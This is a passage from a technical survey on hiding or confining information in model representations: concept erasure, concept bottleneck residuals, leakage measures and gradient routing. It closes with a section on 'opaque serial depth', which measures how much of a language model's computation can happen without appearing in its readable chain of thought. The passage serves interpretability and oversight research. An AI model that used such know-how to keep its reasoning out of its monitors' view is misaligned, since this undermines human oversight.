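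After each round, Akbari and colleagues trained new attackers to predict the attribute and a new classifier to predict the outcome, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The resulting utility–erasure curve shows how much useful information each further step of erasure removes. They used the biographies and two sets of tweets labelled with the author's race. With BERT vectors, their method lowered accuracy on the attribute to roughly chance in every setting, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

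On BERT vectors fine-tuned to predict profession, without outcome labels during erasure, the method took 4,364 seconds to bring accuracy on gender from 99.4% down to chance, and 4,226 of those seconds were spent below 63%. The loss of accuracy on the main task depended heavily on the data. On tweets where race and sentiment were unrelated, lowering the attackers' accuracy on race to 55% reduced accuracy on sentiment from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group had written 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy on sentiment fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

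If the true HSIC were zero, no reader could learn anything about the attribute. Obliviator isn't guaranteed to reach zero, because it minimises an estimate from a finite sample, computed with a random approximation to the kernel, and its training can settle on a poor solution. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. Their evidence of removal therefore comes from testing against attackers, as it does for adversarial training.

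Some of that evidence is better than usual. Near the end of erasure, a network with five hidden layers could barely beat chance even on the examples it had trained on, which suggests that the two groups' representations overlapped. But there is reason for caution from an earlier experiment, in which Akbari and colleagues tried erasing gender in a single pass with a deeper encoder. Neural-network attackers then scored at chance, while a support vector machine scored about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks matched the support vector machine, so they had failed earlier because the original vectors were hard to train on. On the GloVe vectors, the network found information that the support vector machine had missed.

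### Reconstruction and independence together

Independence alone is easy to achieve, since a constant is independent of everything. It is harder to show that an edit removed only the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) address this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data and then rebuilds it. Their encoder turns the representation R into a code T. The decoder receives T and the true attribute S (here, gender) and tries to rebuild R. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times HSIC(T, S). Because the decoder gets S separately, T doesn't need to contain it.

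The guarantee follows from a short calculation. T is a function of R, so adding S to R reveals nothing more about T, and

I(R; T) = I(R, S; T) = I(S; T) + I(R; T | S).

If T is independent of S, the first term on the right is zero, which leaves

I(R; T) = H(R | S) − H(R | T, S).

If the decoder also rebuilds R perfectly, the last term is zero and T contains H(R | S) bits about R. No other function of R that is independent of S can contain more. So a code that meets both conditions hides the attribute from every reader, linear or not, and keeps as much of the other information in R as possible.

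Protection against readers comes entirely from the independence condition, which the theorem assumes. The theorem adds that perfect reconstruction rules out unnecessary loss. In the guarantor example, the code T = x₁ keeps the guarantor answer and drops z. It meets both conditions because the decoder can recover x₂ by multiplying x₁ by the gender sign. The code T = x₂ meets them equally well, but it keeps z and drops the answer the bank can read. The objective does not favor either code, so it protects the attribute without protecting the monitored channel.

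Simai and colleagues prove the result for discrete data, assuming that the representation combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it. If income differed between men and women in a set of loan files, the assumption would fail, and no code could keep all the information about income while hiding gender. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made part of the content depend on the attribute. Attackers never recovered the attribute better than chance, but as the dependence grew, the code lost more of the dependent part while preserving the rest.

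In tests on the biographies with BERT vectors, the method reduced attackers' accuracy on gender to about 56%, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the larger group. The codes still allowed about 74% accuracy on profession. At the same level of erasure, Simai and colleagues measured profession accuracy of about 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. The method's advantage over Obliviator also held for vectors from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA language models. The figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

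The code also has fewer dimensions than the representation, which makes the erasure harder to undo. Simai and colleagues tested this on internal vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with the toxicity of the prompt as the attribute. One comparison method uses a linear map to match the average and covariance of toxic vectors to those of non-toxic ones. It reduced attackers' accuracy from 86.8% to 71.3%, but an attacker who knew the map could invert it and raise the accuracy to 84.9%. Attackers reached 77.1% on vectors that had passed through the 512-number code and the decoder, and they had no inverse to apply. LEACE is not invertible either, because it deletes a dimension.

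Simai and colleagues tested whether the codes were independent of the attribute without relying on attackers. They computed HSIC on tweets outside the training data, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large a value chance would produce. They repeated this on 20 separate samples for each sample size, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one tweet task and 10 of 20 on the other. HSIC was at least 67 times lower than for the original BERT vectors, but the codes did not have the independence that the theorem requires.

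## Penalising or confining the side channel

Adversarial training and concept erasure both try to remove information from a representation, but the bank may want z to keep some information, since z can supply what the ten reasons leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable. A third approach therefore leaves the side channel in place and trains the model to rely on it less, or to use it only for what the concepts cannot express. This approach also needs only the labels the bank already has, because a penalty can be defined using the ten reasons instead of everything outside them.

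### A bottleneck with a residual

Researchers call the unlabelled numbers beside the concepts a residual. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, write such a model as

ŷ = f(g(x), r(x)),

where x is the input, g(x) the predicted concepts, r(x) the residual and f the part of the network that makes the decision. In the loan model, r(x) is the single number z. Without a residual, this is an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

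A residual can greatly improve accuracy. One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20 broader groups as the concepts. Each group contains five classes, so predicting the class from the group alone gives at most 20% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck model, which also had to predict the group, scored 11%, while every version with a residual scored 60%.

The residual z might also encode what the concepts already express. The final layer could then use z to detect a missed payment, instead of using the answer that the bank's staff see.

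Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of preventing such repetition. During training, the final layer always received the true concepts. The task's error signal reached the encoder only through the residual, so the residual was the only side channel to test.

Decorrelation adds a penalty on the covariance between the concepts and the residual. For a batch of b examples, let C hold the concepts and R the residuals, with one example per row. The penalty sums the squared entries of the matrix CᵀR/b, but the published formula skips entries whose row and column numbers match. Skipping them makes sense when a set of variables is compared with itself, because those entries are variances. Here they pair the first concept with the first residual number, the second with the second, and so on, so code that followed the formula exactly would not penalise correlation within those pairs.

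The second method applies whitening, an intermediate step in LEACE, to the concepts and the residual together. Zabounidis and colleagues use an iterative version that they can stop early, because too much normalisation disturbs training.

Both methods deal only with linear dependence, so they can miss a residual that is the product of two concepts, just as LEACE missed the dependence in the guarantor example.

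Mutual information would detect this dependence, but it is hard to compute, so the third method minimises an upper bound on it. A second network, q, learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the encoder minimises

E_paired[log q(r | c)] − E_shuffled[log q(r | c)].

The first average uses each example's own concepts and residual, while the second combines concepts and residuals from unrelated examples. If q matches the true conditional probabilities p(r | c), the difference exceeds the mutual information by

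E_r[log p(r) − E_c log p(r | c)].

This cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality, because p(r) is the average of p(r | c) over the concepts. For example, if z takes two equally common values and matches a yes-or-no concept 80% of the time, the mutual information is 0.28 bits and the bound is 0.6 bits. Both are zero when z and the concept are independent.

The bound can fail when q is inaccurate. This can happen when the encoder adapts faster than q, and the same problem can arise with an adversary.

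### Correcting concepts and scrambling them

Zabounidis and colleagues replaced parts of each model's representation to find out what the model relied on. They substituted the correct concepts, then the concepts predicted for another image chosen at random, and then a random residual. The clearest results come from a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Every image of a species received the same concepts by majority vote, so the concepts were complete. An ordinary bottleneck model given the correct concepts identified 99% of the birds.

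| Model | Unchanged | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Unconstrained residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Decorrelation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Mutual-information minimisation | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

With an unconstrained residual, the model lost only four points of accuracy when it received another bird's concepts, so anyone reading its concept layer would have learned very little about how it reached its decisions. Decorrelation and whitening still left it 60% or 61% accurate with random concepts. Mutual-information minimisation lowered this to 19%, but a random residual then reduced accuracy by 32 points, so even this model depended heavily on a residual that the task did not require.

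The results with correct concepts show almost none of this. All four residual models improved when given correct concepts, and whitening and mutual-information minimisation both reached 0.96, although their accuracies with random concepts differed by 41 points.

A small example explains why correction is the weaker test. Suppose one reason c, coded as 1 or −1, settles whether an applicant will repay, and z is an exact copy of it. The final layer computes

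score = αc + (1 − α)z.

When c is correct, the score equals c for every α, so a model that relies almost wholly on z gives the same scores as one that ignores it. Scrambling replaces c with the value from a random applicant, so that c and z can disagree. If α is below one half, z outweighs c and every decision is still correct. If α is above one half, the decisions follow the random applicant's c and, with equal numbers of good and bad risks, are right only half the time.

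Scrambling has a limitation too, since it gives identical results for α = 0.4 and α = 0. It can also fail to detect that a model uses its residual if the model needs both the concepts and the residual. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, random concepts lowered the whitened model's accuracy to 0.38, about the same as the 0.39 of a model without a residual. But a random residual lowered it from 0.71 to 0.56, so the model was using its residual. A random residual lowered the accuracy of the model trained with mutual-information minimisation only from 0.67 to 0.66.

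The penalty also works less well when the concepts predict little, because training still rewards the final layer for using the residual. On CIFAR-100, mutual-information minimisation kept accuracy at 60% and cut accuracy with random concepts from 59% to 8%. Supplying the correct concepts raised accuracy to 83%, compared with 72% for the unconstrained residual. When Zabounidis and colleagues instead used the original bird labels, which are noisy and vary between images of the same species, the model still scored 54% with random concepts. The penalty also lowered its ordinary accuracy by three points.

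Correcting a concept can even make a decision worse. Suppose a missed payment subtracts 2 from an applicant's score and the other answers add 3. The applicant missed a payment but will repay the loan. The encoder wrongly records no missed payment, but z subtracts 2 instead, so the score is 1 and the bank lends. If a member of staff corrects the answer while z stays the same, the model subtracts 2 twice, the score falls to -1, and the bank refuses the loan.

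Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, all with a residual, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any point. Among models trained to perform well once every concept was correct, 91.2% of the orders were harmful. Adding a penalty for each single correction that raised the loss cut this to 51.4%. The rises were small, and the penalty reduced the average largest rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

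The penalty makes corrections safer, but it does not stop the model from using the side channel. If the final layer did not use the concepts at all, no correction could change the loss, and the penalty would be zero.

### Penalising reliance directly

Debot and Marra argue that separating the residual from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for decisions to rest on the concepts. An independent residual can still determine the decision by supplying information that the concepts lack, and a model can ignore the residual whatever it contains. They therefore measure how much the model relies on the residual and penalise that reliance.

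They run each model in two modes. In default mode, z depends on the input as usual. In bottleneck mode, z takes a value unrelated to the input, such as its average over the training data, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same decision:

SIS = E[1(y_x = ȳ_x)],

where y_x is the default decision for input x, ȳ_x is the bottleneck decision, and 1(·) equals one if they agree and zero otherwise.

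The two loan applicants whose ten answers, together with the constant, contributed 0.4 to the score had totals of 1.0 and −1.1 in default mode. If z averages zero across all applicants, both score 0.4 in bottleneck mode and get the loan. Only the second applicant's decision changes, so the SIS for this pair is 50%. The first applicant counts as independent of the side channel even though z had added 0.6 to the score. SIS measures how often z decides the outcome, so it can miss a consistent influence that never moves a score across the cut-off.

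Training cannot use this count directly, because a small change in the weights usually alters no decision and so gives no gradient. The penalty instead compares the probabilities in the two modes. For each example, training maximises

log p(y | c, x) + α log p(c | x) − β DIV(p(y | c, x) ‖ p(ȳ | c)),

where α now weights the concept predictions, β sets the strength of the penalty, and DIV is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the loan scores become probabilities through the usual logistic function, the first applicant's probability of repayment falls from 0.73 to 0.60 in bottleneck mode and the second's rises from 0.25 to 0.60. With total variation distance, which here is just the difference in probability, the penalties are 0.13 and 0.35. So the first applicant contributes to the penalty despite contributing nothing to the measured loss of independence.

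Debot and Marra tested the penalty on pairs of handwritten digits, where ordinary training had produced models that used a side channel they did not need. When the final part of the model was a neural network, the penalty let the model reach high accuracy without relying on the side channel. On photographs of faces, where the concepts were incomplete, the most accurate linear model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. In a linear model that predicted whether a person was young, the largest weights had been mostly on unlabelled neurons, and the penalty shifted weight towards named attributes such as grey hair.

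Despite those results, reducing reliance on the side channel can lower accuracy. Across the range of penalty weights, the face models became less accurate as they became more independent of the side channel, and the developer chooses the balance by setting β.

They also compared the penalty with switching off the whole side channel at random during training, the method in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. Random switching raised SIS only as far as it could without losing accuracy. Its average loss shows why. If training switches z off with probability p, the loss is

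p L(c, 0) + (1 − p) L(c, z).

The first term rewards good decisions without z. But nothing penalises a difference between the two modes, so the final layer still gains by using z whenever z is on.

Results on images of clothing in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* fit this explanation. The true concepts alone allowed 60% accuracy because they could not separate classes such as shirts and T-shirts. A model with the side channel reached 92.4%, close to an ordinary network's 92.7%, and accuracy stayed at about that level even when training randomly switched the channel off almost all the time. The side channel's outputs varied widely for shirts and T-shirts but were nearly constant for trousers, which the concepts could identify. Random switching had therefore directed the side channel to the classes the concepts could not separate, without discouraging its use for them.

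The same work measures how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts rather than the side channel, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. With almost no random switching, the concepts' share fell below the work's recommended minimum of one half.

### How precise the score is

A bank would have to estimate SIS from a sample of applicants. Debot and Marra give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 test examples, and state that the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 62%. The formula they use, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a wider interval. For n independent examples,

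P(|estimate − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 examples, so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would take about 4,600 examples. With 1,000, the right-hand side for that margin is 0.90, so the inequality guarantees it with only about 10% confidence.

The difference matters most for a model that seems to have no side channel. Even if all 1,000 test decisions stayed the same in bottleneck mode, z could still change up to 4.3% of decisions among applicants in general, according to this calculation. The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble the test sample.

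### When a linear decision layer needs the side channel

The penalty has a harder limit when the final layer is too simple for the task. One example is the earlier outcome that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is true (XOR). In Debot and Marra's construction, one unlabelled neuron encodes "the first but not the second", another encodes "the second but not the first", and the final layer gets every case right by adding them.

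In bottleneck mode, a weighted sum of the two concepts can get at most three of the four combinations right. So if the combinations are equally common and the default decisions are always correct, SIS cannot exceed 75%. A stronger penalty can raise SIS above 75% only by making some default decisions wrong.

Requiring the residual to be strictly independent of the concepts would cause the same problem, because both neurons depend entirely on the concepts. Decorrelation, a weaker penalty, would still allow a residual equal to the product of the two concepts. That residual solves the task on its own, so decorrelation preserves accuracy here because it leaves the side channel open.

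On the digit-sum task, linear models were either accurate and fully dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and inaccurate. Debot and Marra avoided this trade-off with a model that decides by applying logical rules to the concepts. The model had not learned rules that solved the task, but when they supplied rules from a decision tree, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence. A penalty on z cannot make the bank's weighted sum account for combinations of reasons, but the bank could likewise replace the sum with rules that do, and its staff could still read them.

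### Confining what a model learns

All these penalties add a term to the loss, and the optimiser determines which weights change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls this directly by labelling training examples by type and letting each type update only a chosen part of the network. The developer therefore assigns the contents of the side channel and can later delete it.

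Where gradient reversal multiplies the slope of the loss by −λ on the backward pass, gradient routing multiplies it by a mask that depends on the example. For example i and a neuron v that feeds neurons u,

∂L/∂v = Σ_u m_i(v, u) · (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v),

where a mask m of 1 lets the slope through, 0 blocks it, and values of 1 everywhere give ordinary training. In code, a layer's output a becomes

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

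where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no slope backwards. The two parts always add up to a, so the mask changes what the network learns from an example without changing what it computes.

Suppose the bank wants z to hold what the model learns from business loans. For those files, it sets the mask to 1 for z and 0 for the ten reasons. The task's error then changes the encoder weights that produce z but not those used only for the reasons. Replacing z with a constant after training should remove what the model learned from business loans and leave the rest. But the mask limits only learning, so z can still respond to any applicant's file.

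Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that turned images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and rebuilt the images from it. Digits 0 to 4 trained one half of the code and digits 5 to 9 the other, with an added penalty that favoured small values in the code. The researchers then trained separate decoders, which could not affect the code, to rebuild every digit from one half. The decoder given the half for 5 to 9 rebuilt those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving digits out of training would not have achieved this, because codes learned from only five digits also represented the other five well. As in any test with an attacker, the result depends on a decoder's failure, and a stronger decoder might succeed.

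Masks also have an advantage over rewards and penalties when supervision is patchy. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. The training program could identify the square only in some episodes, and the agent could see in advance whether it would. An agent trained on rewards alone avoided ghosts under supervision and sought nearby ones without it. Gradient routing used the supervised episodes to train a separate module for each goal, and the researchers then used the diamond module to steer the agent. With 5% of squares supervised, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

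One experiment, in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on biology texts related to weapons risks by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, so the units had clearly held more than virology. The effect was larger on the biology texts only after brief retraining on general text and then on two of the biology texts, which reduced the increases to 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on general text.

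### How much leaked into the other parameters

In the loan example, blocking the slope at the ten reasons protects the encoder weights behind them, but business loans still change the final layer's weights w₁ to w₁₀, because the slopes for those weights do not pass through the mask. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fixed this in language models in *Beyond Data Filtering* by masking the slopes of the weights themselves.

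Their method reserves a small set of weights, θ_forget, for the knowledge that the developer may want to delete, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as containing that knowledge runs through the whole network but updates only θ_forget.
- Text labelled as safe runs with θ_forget set to zero, so the other weights learn to manage alone.
- Unlabelled text updates everything, as in ordinary training.

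At the end, the developer sets θ_forget to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and chose Spanish as the knowledge to delete. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate imperfect labelling, then measured how much Spanish the model still knew after deletion.

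They did this by comparing the routed model with ordinary models trained on all the English text and varying amounts of Spanish. Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model needs to match the routed model's loss on Spanish after deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the routed model's training data. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After deletion, it did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007.

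For this model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Discarding the labelled Spanish and training an ordinary model on the rest would give a leakage of 1 by this definition, because the model would learn in full from whatever Spanish the filter missed. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The low leakage is likely due in part to what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled Spanish has trained the reserved weights, they also help predict unlabelled Spanish, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish produced its largest relative updates in the reserved weights. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot fully explain the low leakage.

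The ratio does not measure mutual information, and it can be small even when the absolute amount of leakage is not. A leakage of 0.02 with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled would be equivalent to ordinary training on nearly 6 million Spanish tokens, which could be too much if the knowledge were dangerous.

A more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other topics also contain biology. After deletion, the routed model performed worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles, or without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Restoring the original performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. On general topics, the routed model did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less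 computing. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it did only as well as one trained with 38% less, so the deletion also removed a good deal of related knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, each trained on its own type of data, so that one training run approximates five models trained on differently filtered data.

All of this requires a developer to sort examples by what they teach. That works better for Spanish or virology than for the bank, because every loan file contains both information that the ten reasons express and information that they leave out. A label on the whole file cannot send one part to the reasons and the other to z. The bank could instead route by type of error, using only concept errors to train the reasons and only repayment errors to train z. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a model this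 way, and without a further penalty it hardly used its concepts.

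## Removing the other path by design

A penalty can discourage only the routes that its measure detects, while the task loss rewards any useful route that the measure misses. A decorrelation penalty, for example, can miss a route that carries the product of two reasons. A developer who finds such a gap can add another penalty, but the task loss will still reward any useful route that the penalties miss, as long as the ten reasons leave part of the target unpredicted.

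The bank could delete z instead. The final layer would then have no input for z, so no amount of training could make it depend on z unless somebody changed the architecture. The bank can confirm this by reading the model's code, without training any attackers. But deleting z closes only the route around the channel. The same information can still travel in the decimals of the ten scores, so the design has to restrict those too.

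### Rounded answers and a separate final layer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares three ways of training these models. Joint training adjusts the encoder and the final layer together, so errors in the decision also change the concept scores. Sequential training first trains the encoder to predict the concept labels, then trains the final layer on the encoder's scores. Independent training trains the final layer on the true yes-or-no concept labels, so that layer never sees the encoder's scores during training.

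*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines a hard bottleneck as one that combines independent training with yes-or-no concepts. Suppose the bank's final layer has learned from true answers to subtract 2 for a missed payment. Without rounding, it would subtract 1.46 for a score of 0.731 and 1.82 for a score of 0.912, so the decimals could still change a decision even though the layer never learned to use them. With rounding, it would subtract 2 for both scores.

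Without independent training, an encoder whose answers are rounded can still pass information through its mistakes. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have a guarantor, and half of each group will repay. The encoder gets 90 answers right but wrongly records a guarantor for ten applicants who have none and will repay. Of the 60 recorded as having a guarantor, 35 will repay (58%), compared with 15 of the other 40 (38%). The recorded answer therefore predicts repayment, although the true answer does not. Joint training can reward such mistakes. Independent training does not use the repayment error to train the encoder, and the final layer learns from true answers that a guarantor makes no difference here.

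Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, compared training methods for models that graded arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of ten medical concepts at a time. Averaged over the ten concepts, predictions from the true concept had an error of 0.69 on the grading scale. The error was 0.68 with independent training, 0.64 with sequential training and 0.47 with joint training. The jointly trained models did far better than a single true concept allows, so their concept scores must have carried information beyond the concept.

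### Why scores leak without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found the same kind of leakage even when the concepts were useless, which suggests that the sequential models' slightly lower error was not due to chance. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true answer to both was always no. A second network, given only the encoder's scores, still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

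The encoder had received no information about which digits were odd. But a classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from its decision boundary, so it also gives information about where the input lies. An encoder trained only to detect missed payments might give 0.02 to a high earner and 0.30 to a low earner, even if neither has missed a payment. A final layer trained on those scores could then use the missed-payment score as a rough measure of income.

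Leakage is worse when a needed concept is missing. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the model had to say whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. They measured how often a random case where the answer was yes scored above a random case where it was no, counting ties as half. Knowing only whether those two numbers were positive allows a score of at most 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

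Later researchers have tried to measure leakage directly. Parisini and colleagues turn the definition of task leakage into a score between 0 and 1,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

and define a similar score for leakage between concepts. For hard bottlenecks, neither score differed significantly from zero on any dataset they tried. For soft models, which pass on decimal scores, giving more weight to the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Beyond a certain weight, models learned the task poorly or leaked more.

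Parisini and colleagues also show that a model can leak even when its accuracy is high. Two soft models trained on images of simple shapes were both 100% accurate on the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced every concept score with the true answer, one model matched the task accuracy of a final layer trained on true answers, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage, I(Y; Ĉ | C), by training one classifier on the true concepts C and another on C plus the scores Ĉ. The estimate is the second classifier's advantage over the first. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as they should, but a few were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. This can happen because the estimate is the difference between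 two classifiers, each with its own errors. So a small estimate is weak evidence that a soft bottleneck is free of leakage.

Some newer models let concepts influence one another, which could create a new route for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests one such model with shuffled concept labels, which should make accurate classification impossible without leakage. That model and a hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance, while a model with continuous concept scores was almost as accurate as it was with the real labels.

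Parisini and colleagues say hard concepts cannot leak, by construction, while Makonnen and colleagues say they can, though less than soft ones. Makonnen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of possible images. Ten of these concepts predicted whether a digit was even with 73% accuracy as yes-or-no labels and 83% as scores. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78% and 92%. Much of the disagreement is about how to define leakage. A random yes-or-no label does contain information about the digit, but Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true label contains. For the bank, this means that a hard bottleneck restricts decisions to the ten reasons but doesn't ensure that those reasons are good.

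### How much a channel can carry

Rounding also puts a limit on the channel that does not depend on any measurement. If a channel can take N different values, then for any input X,

I(X; Ĉ) ≤ H(Ĉ) ≤ log₂ N.

The first step holds because the information a channel carries cannot exceed the uncertainty about its value, and the second because that uncertainty is greatest when all N values are equally likely. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits about an applicant. Ten scores stored as 32-bit numbers could carry up to 320 bits. With the yes-or-no answers, the bank could print its whole decision rule as a table with 1,024 rows and have its staff check every row.

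The same calculation applies to text. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. Google's Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144, so each token carries at most 18 bits. The internal vector behind each token has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total, about a thousand times as many. But a chain of thought has many tokens, and 500 tokens from the 100,000-token vocabulary could carry 8,300 bits, far more than the bank's ten unrounded scores.

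These bounds limit the amount of information but not its content. A yes-or-no loan decision needs only one bit, so a badly trained encoder could put the whole decision into "missed a payment" without exceeding the limit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the hard design, which it credits to Havasi and colleagues, as an ad hoc information bottleneck. An ordinary information bottleneck balances compression against keeping information about a chosen factor, whereas rounding discards the decimals, which lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete.

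### Certifying every possible decision rule

When a representation can take only a few values, one can also prove things about every classifier that might use it. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this for fairness. Its encoder sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so no later classifier can tell people in the same cell apart.

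Suppose a bank's encoder has three cells. Men fall into them in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and women in the proportions 30%, 30% and 40%. Lending only to the first cell would approve 50% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. No other rule can do worse. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of men and women in cell i, the gap in favour of men is largest when the bank lends exactly where pᵢ exceeds qᵢ, which gives

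largest gap = Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ) − 1.

Here that is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the largest gap in favour of women is the same. The best possible attacker's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on men and on women, is half of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 60%. With a few cells, the best attacker guesses, for each cell, the group more likely to fall into it, whereas with a neural encoder a researcher has to train attackers and hope that one comes close to the best.

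The true shares are unknown, so Jovanović and colleagues estimate them from a sample and allow for sampling error in three places: the overall size of each group, the mix of groups in each cell, and the average across cells. The limit holds with 95% confidence for every classifier, including one designed to discriminate, but it assumes that future people come from the same population as the sample.

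Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions. Each question should separate people by outcome while keeping the two groups mixed, so training chooses the split that minimises

(1 − γ)G_outcome + γ(0.5 − G_group).

G is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one kind of person in a cell. G is zero when everyone in the cell is alike and 0.5 when the mix is even. γ sets how much fairness matters.

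One such encoder allowed 79.3% accuracy on a set of health records with age as the protected attribute. A simple neural network trained on its output treated the two age groups differently by 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same output, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some were less fair than the first network, but all stayed below the limit. In the main experiments, the most accurate version of the method was at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier with no fairness restriction.

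Certificates can also be too loose to help much. When Jovanović and colleagues reused encoders for new prediction tasks, one classifier had a measured gap of at most 5 points but a certified limit of 57. The procedure would also apply to the bank's ten rounded reasons, since they are a finite representation, but 10,000 applicants spread over 1,024 cells leave about ten in each. For a cell with five men and five women, a 95% confidence interval for the share of men runs from 19% to 81%. The certificate also covers only the labelled attribute.

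### The longest unread computation in a language model

The architecture of most language models forces some of their reasoning into text. These models are transformers, which compute each token by passing vectors up through a fixed stack of layers. The top layer's result can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, so a calculation that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows has to go through the text.

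Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument precise. They break a network into simple operations that each take at most two numbers, and count the longest chain of operations from input to output. In the bank's original final layer, the eleven multiplications can happen at the same time, which counts as one step. Adding twelve numbers in pairs takes four more, so the depth is five. Since different circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one:

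Depth(f) = min over circuits C of max over paths P in C of length(P).

The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without that restriction, a giant table of all possible answers would count as a shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the largest depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, every token is a readable point, so the measure covers one pass through the network, however long the chain of thought. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from circuits they could write down. At maximum text length, the bounds for the Gemma 3 models ranged from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text's length adds only 8 to the bound.

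Other architectures allow much longer unread computations. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each internal vector, and K the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing text.

| Design | What passes from step to step | Opaque depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Tokens | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state carried along the text | (L + T) log D |
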